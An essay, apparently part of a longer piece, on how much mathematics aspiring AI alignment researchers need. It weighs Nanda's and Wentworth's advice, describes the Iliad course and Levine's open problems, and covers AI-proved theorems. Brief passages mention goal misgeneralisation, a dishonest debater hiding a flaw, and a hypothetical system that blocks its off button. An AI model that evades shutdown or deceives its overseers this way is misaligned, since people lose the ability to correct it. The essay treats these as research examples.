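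The learner can often check mathematics like this without relying on the model tutoring them. They can predict the rank of M and then compute it from GPT-2 Small's published weights, or find a vector that W_V sends to zero, add it to x and confirm that Mx stays the same. The computation will reveal a mistake even if the tutor makes the same one. For the same reason, Nanda tells people not to let a model write their code while working through ARENA, though he expects them to use one heavily for coding once they start doing research.

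### What learning on demand can miss

Nanda wrote the guide for one kind of research. It doesn't prepare readers to prove theorems about agents, and he says that most industry labs expect considerably better engineering than it teaches. The main evidence for his approach is his experience as a mentor. Wiblin reports that Nanda has supervised 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. But mentors choose able applicants, and nobody has compared these researchers with a similar group who studied more mathematics first. Nanda also has a mathematics degree, so he may underestimate how much practice fluency takes.

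A more basic objection, and part of Wentworth's case for breadth, is that people can't look up a tool they have never heard of. The attention head provides an example. The singular value decomposition of M gives at most 64 directions, all at right angles, but a model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Sparse coding, a field of mathematics, deals with this problem by looking for large sets of overlapping directions. A learner who knew only the decomposition would still get directions from it, with no sign that another method might fit better.

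Nanda answers that working on a project shows people which gaps in their knowledge matter. For example, someone who looks at the texts that activate each direction may notice that several unrelated concepts are mixed together. They can then describe this specific problem to a mentor or a language model and spend half a day learning what they need about sparse coding, which Nanda considers perfectly reasonable. Without a project, they would have had to guess in advance that sparse coding was worth studying, along with dozens of subjects they turned out not to need.

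This answer is good as long as the gap shows up in the results. Nanda tries to make that more likely by advising researchers to read their raw data, compare every method with simpler ones, and list the ways a result could be false before they believe it. Those habits help much less in agent foundations, where a researcher can hold a mistaken definition for years without any experiment going wrong.

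## Where the answers part and what the evidence shows

### What the work uses

For a long time, people who wanted to do that kind of theory had little guidance beyond reading lists, each reflecting what a few researchers had found useful. Since April 2026 they can also look at the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course for people trained in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs it.

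Iliad's general prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science. It also describes "general mathematical maturity" as very valuable. Set theory, topology, abstract algebra and category theory are not on the list. Löb's theorem shares a single day with logical uncertainty and decision theory.

The April course had 20 one-day modules, each with about six and a half hours of learning. Iliad compares it with ARENA and tells applicants to "expect more math and less coding". One module taught ML engineering. On the day about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, students could choose between theory problems and ARENA's coding exercises.

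Some modules need more depth than the prerequisites suggest. One covers debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people judging them. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Students prove that DEBATE = PSPACE. This means that if both sides argue perfectly, debates with a fast judge can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Fast" and "modest" mean that time and memory grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question.)

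The proof has two halves:

1. Every problem of this kind translates into a statement about yes-or-no variables, such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x". One debater defends the statement and chooses the values after "there is". The opponent chooses the values after "for every". Here the opponent picks x, and the defender wins by picking the other value for y. If the statement is "there is a y that differs from every x", the defender has to choose first and loses, as they should, because the statement is false. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the judge checks only the one that the debaters chose.
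2. In the other direction, a computer can work out who would win any such debate by trying every line of play in turn. This may take an enormous amount of time, but the computer only has to remember the line it is currently trying.

Anyone can follow the example in a few minutes. Proving that every such problem has a translation takes some complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A student who wants to apply the theorem also has to notice that it assumes perfect debaters. Real debaters have limits, and the module covers one resulting failure, in which a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many steps that the honest one can't find the mistake.

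Singular learning theory uses more advanced mathematics, though it starts from a simple idea. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and let K measure how far its predictions are from the truth. In a textbook case K = a² + b², so only one setting is perfect, and the settings with K below some small ε form a disc of area πε. Levine gives the example K = a²b², where every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. The settings with K below ε now form a cross around the two axes, with area

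4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

For ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, which is about 700 times as large. As ε shrinks, the disc's area falls in proportion to ε and the cross's roughly in proportion to √ε. The power of ε, 1 for the disc and ½ for the cross, is the learning coefficient λ. Sumio Watanabe proved that if a learner weighs all settings by Bayes's rule, its expected error on new data after n examples is about λ/n. The second model therefore has about half the error of the first, although both have two parameters.

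Checking those areas takes only calculus, but real networks are harder to analyze. Researchers can calculate λ by hand only for small models, using algebraic geometry. For large models, they estimate it by running gradient descent with added noise and measuring how far the error rises, which is mostly ML engineering. Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, and extending it to gradient descent is an open problem. Solving that problem takes far more mathematics than using the estimates.

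Levine's September 2026 survey sorts open problems by mathematical field so that mathematicians with no experience of AI safety can find problems in their own. One problem is based on a video-game agent that was meant to fetch a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to move right instead. Levine asks how likely a small network is to learn the wrong goal if the coin's position is random in a small fraction of training runs. The answer is known for linear models but not for networks with as few as two hidden neurons.

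Several of the problems start with a computation, so the mathematicians Levine wants to recruit will also need some programming. The survey is good evidence that trained mathematicians can find problems to work on in alignment, but weaker evidence that alignment needs their solutions, because Levine chose problems that suit mathematicians.

University courses on the subject overlap less than one might expect. Roth's graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, draws heavily on economics. It includes Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This matters when training a model on the preferences of people who disagree. The autumn course described in the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) covers topics including learning theory, geometry, game theory and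 logic. It has no formal prerequisites, but asks students to aim for an original research project within a term. Both courses include debate, as Iliad's does. Beyond linear algebra and probability, the mathematics a theorist should learn depends largely on the problem they choose.

### Studying before research or during it

Admission requirements give some idea of how much mathematics a person needs to begin. Iliad's April course had 40 applicants and a cohort of 16. Someone interested in a later round, who wasn't a mathematics major but had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, asked whether that was enough. The organiser replied that this person would probably have got into the April course, but couldn't say how the bar would change. This background amounts to about five courses, far less than the five or six years of study Wentworth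 describes.

This is weak evidence because the course was new and had few applicants, and Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) gives "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for selection in later rounds. An entry requirement also shows only what the organisers think people need to follow the teaching. Participants in April mostly recommended the course, though some found the teaching uneven or weren't convinced by the choice of topics.

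People who worked through the long reading lists have mixed feelings about having done so. One researcher, who remembered little formal mathematics, started on MIRI's guide in 2018 and read textbooks on set theory, linear algebra, statistics, logic, real analysis, topology and more. After finishing a PhD on alignment, the researcher called part of the effort a mistake. Studying subjects such as analysis and topology had been an attempt to catch up with admired thinkers, and following a list of prerequisites had given a comforting sense of direction. The researcher was still glad to have learned a lot of mathematics, and had used it to prove when AI systems tend to seek power.

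The same person also regretted spending too long on familiar problems because proving theorems about them felt good, whether or not the theorems mattered. Mathematical training evidently doesn't prevent the drift towards easy problems that Wentworth complains of, and it may make the drift harder to notice, since a new theorem looks like progress.

Another learner had a grant for six months of self-study and picked whatever sounded interesting from MIRI's and Wentworth's lists. The learner advised others to follow their curiosity, but also to read some concrete alignment results early to see what kind of mathematics they use. This is close to Nanda's view, although the learner was preparing for more theoretical work.

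Wentworth has remarked that people tend to recommend the path they took themselves. His own recommendations fit this pattern, and those of others who spent years on mathematics may partly reflect a wish not to think of those years as wasted. Nanda is an exception, because he advises newcomers to learn much less mathematics than his own degree covered. His advice is more credible because it goes against his own path, though he can't easily tell how much the degree still helps him.

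Nobody has properly compared the two routes. Suppose a quarter of those who start with a project are doing good alignment research two years later, and that studying theory first would raise this to a half. A trial would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about seven cohorts the size of April's. Iliad scheduled six courses for 2026, so somebody could run such a trial if enough applicants agreed to be assigned to a group at random.

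### When AI proves the theorems

Years of practice at proving theorems seem less worthwhile if AI can do the proving. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

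In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with many consequences for prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean checks the steps, but a person still has to check that the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on mean what they should.

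Some people who want mathematicians to move into AI safety conclude that the main thing humans can still add is research taste, meaning the ability to choose the right questions and formal definitions. A result from the same month illustrates this. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a certain kind of polynomial always has at least one variable with a substantial influence on its value. They also established the link to quantum computers, proving that if the conjecture was true, quantum computers could have no dramatic advantage on most inputs for a broad class of yes-or-no problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI supplied the missing proof 17 years later.

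Definitions matter even more in alignment, because a proof about the wrong definition can give false reassurance. Levine imagines an AI tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Suppose a researcher wants to show that an AI system will let people switch it off, and asks a prover to prove "whenever someone presses the off button, the system stops". The prover succeeds, but the statement is also true of a system that locks the door so that nobody ever reaches the button. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who thought about the statement would see the problem. This takes fairly elementary mathematics. The researcher needs to read "whenever" as a logician would, and habitually look for unwelcome cases that satisfy a definition.

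Choosing questions is less certain to remain a human job. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and the problems that passed became the starting point for a public collection. During these checks, Sol also found a gap in Critch's published proof that FairBots with limited time cooperate, and Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. Levine still chose the survey's structure, but AI already does some of the work of posing problems too, which matters for anyone planning a career around it. *Math after AI*, an essay from August 2026, warns that people who hope AI can't pose problems or build theories will be disappointed.

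AI may take longer to master experimental work than mathematical proof. A model can use Lean to check immediately whether a proof works, while an experiment costs money and can give misleading results. If that difference matters, experimental judgment could stay scarce for longer than skill at proving, which would support Nanda's advice. But AI's rapid progress in mathematics is a reason not to count on experimental judgment staying scarce.

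In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, each of which had an unpublished proof of about five pages. Two commercial models did poorly on them, but Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six. In March, Avigad concluded in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI would soon prove theorems better than people do. He still wants students to learn core mathematical ideas, because mathematics lets people ask precise questions and demand answers they can check. Without it, he thinks, they would hand over their decisions to systems they don't understand.

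Avigad's best example is a group that was translating Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean. A company's AI finished first. Avigad calls the finished code, on its own, "close to worthless", since nobody doubted the theorem. The group had wanted to understand the mathematics better and build tools for later work. In alignment, a bare proof could be worth more. A machine-checked proof that a system met a correct definition of safe behaviour would be valuable even if no human could follow it. Agent foundations doesn't yet have such definitions, and theorists there often prove things to find out whether a definition is any good. For that, they have to understand the proof, or at least why it works.

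It is uncertain how much training this understanding will take. *Math after AI* expects people to keep up by using more powerful abstractions, much as undergraduates now learn in a few years what took mathematicians centuries to develop. The first reports were less encouraging. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She got further by asking a model to state what one of the central constructions guaranteed, which it did by combining claims from all over the paper. A newcomer wouldn't have known to ask for this. Moshkovitz learned what to ask from her own attempts at a proof, and nobody knows whether students who leave the proving to AI will learn it some other way.
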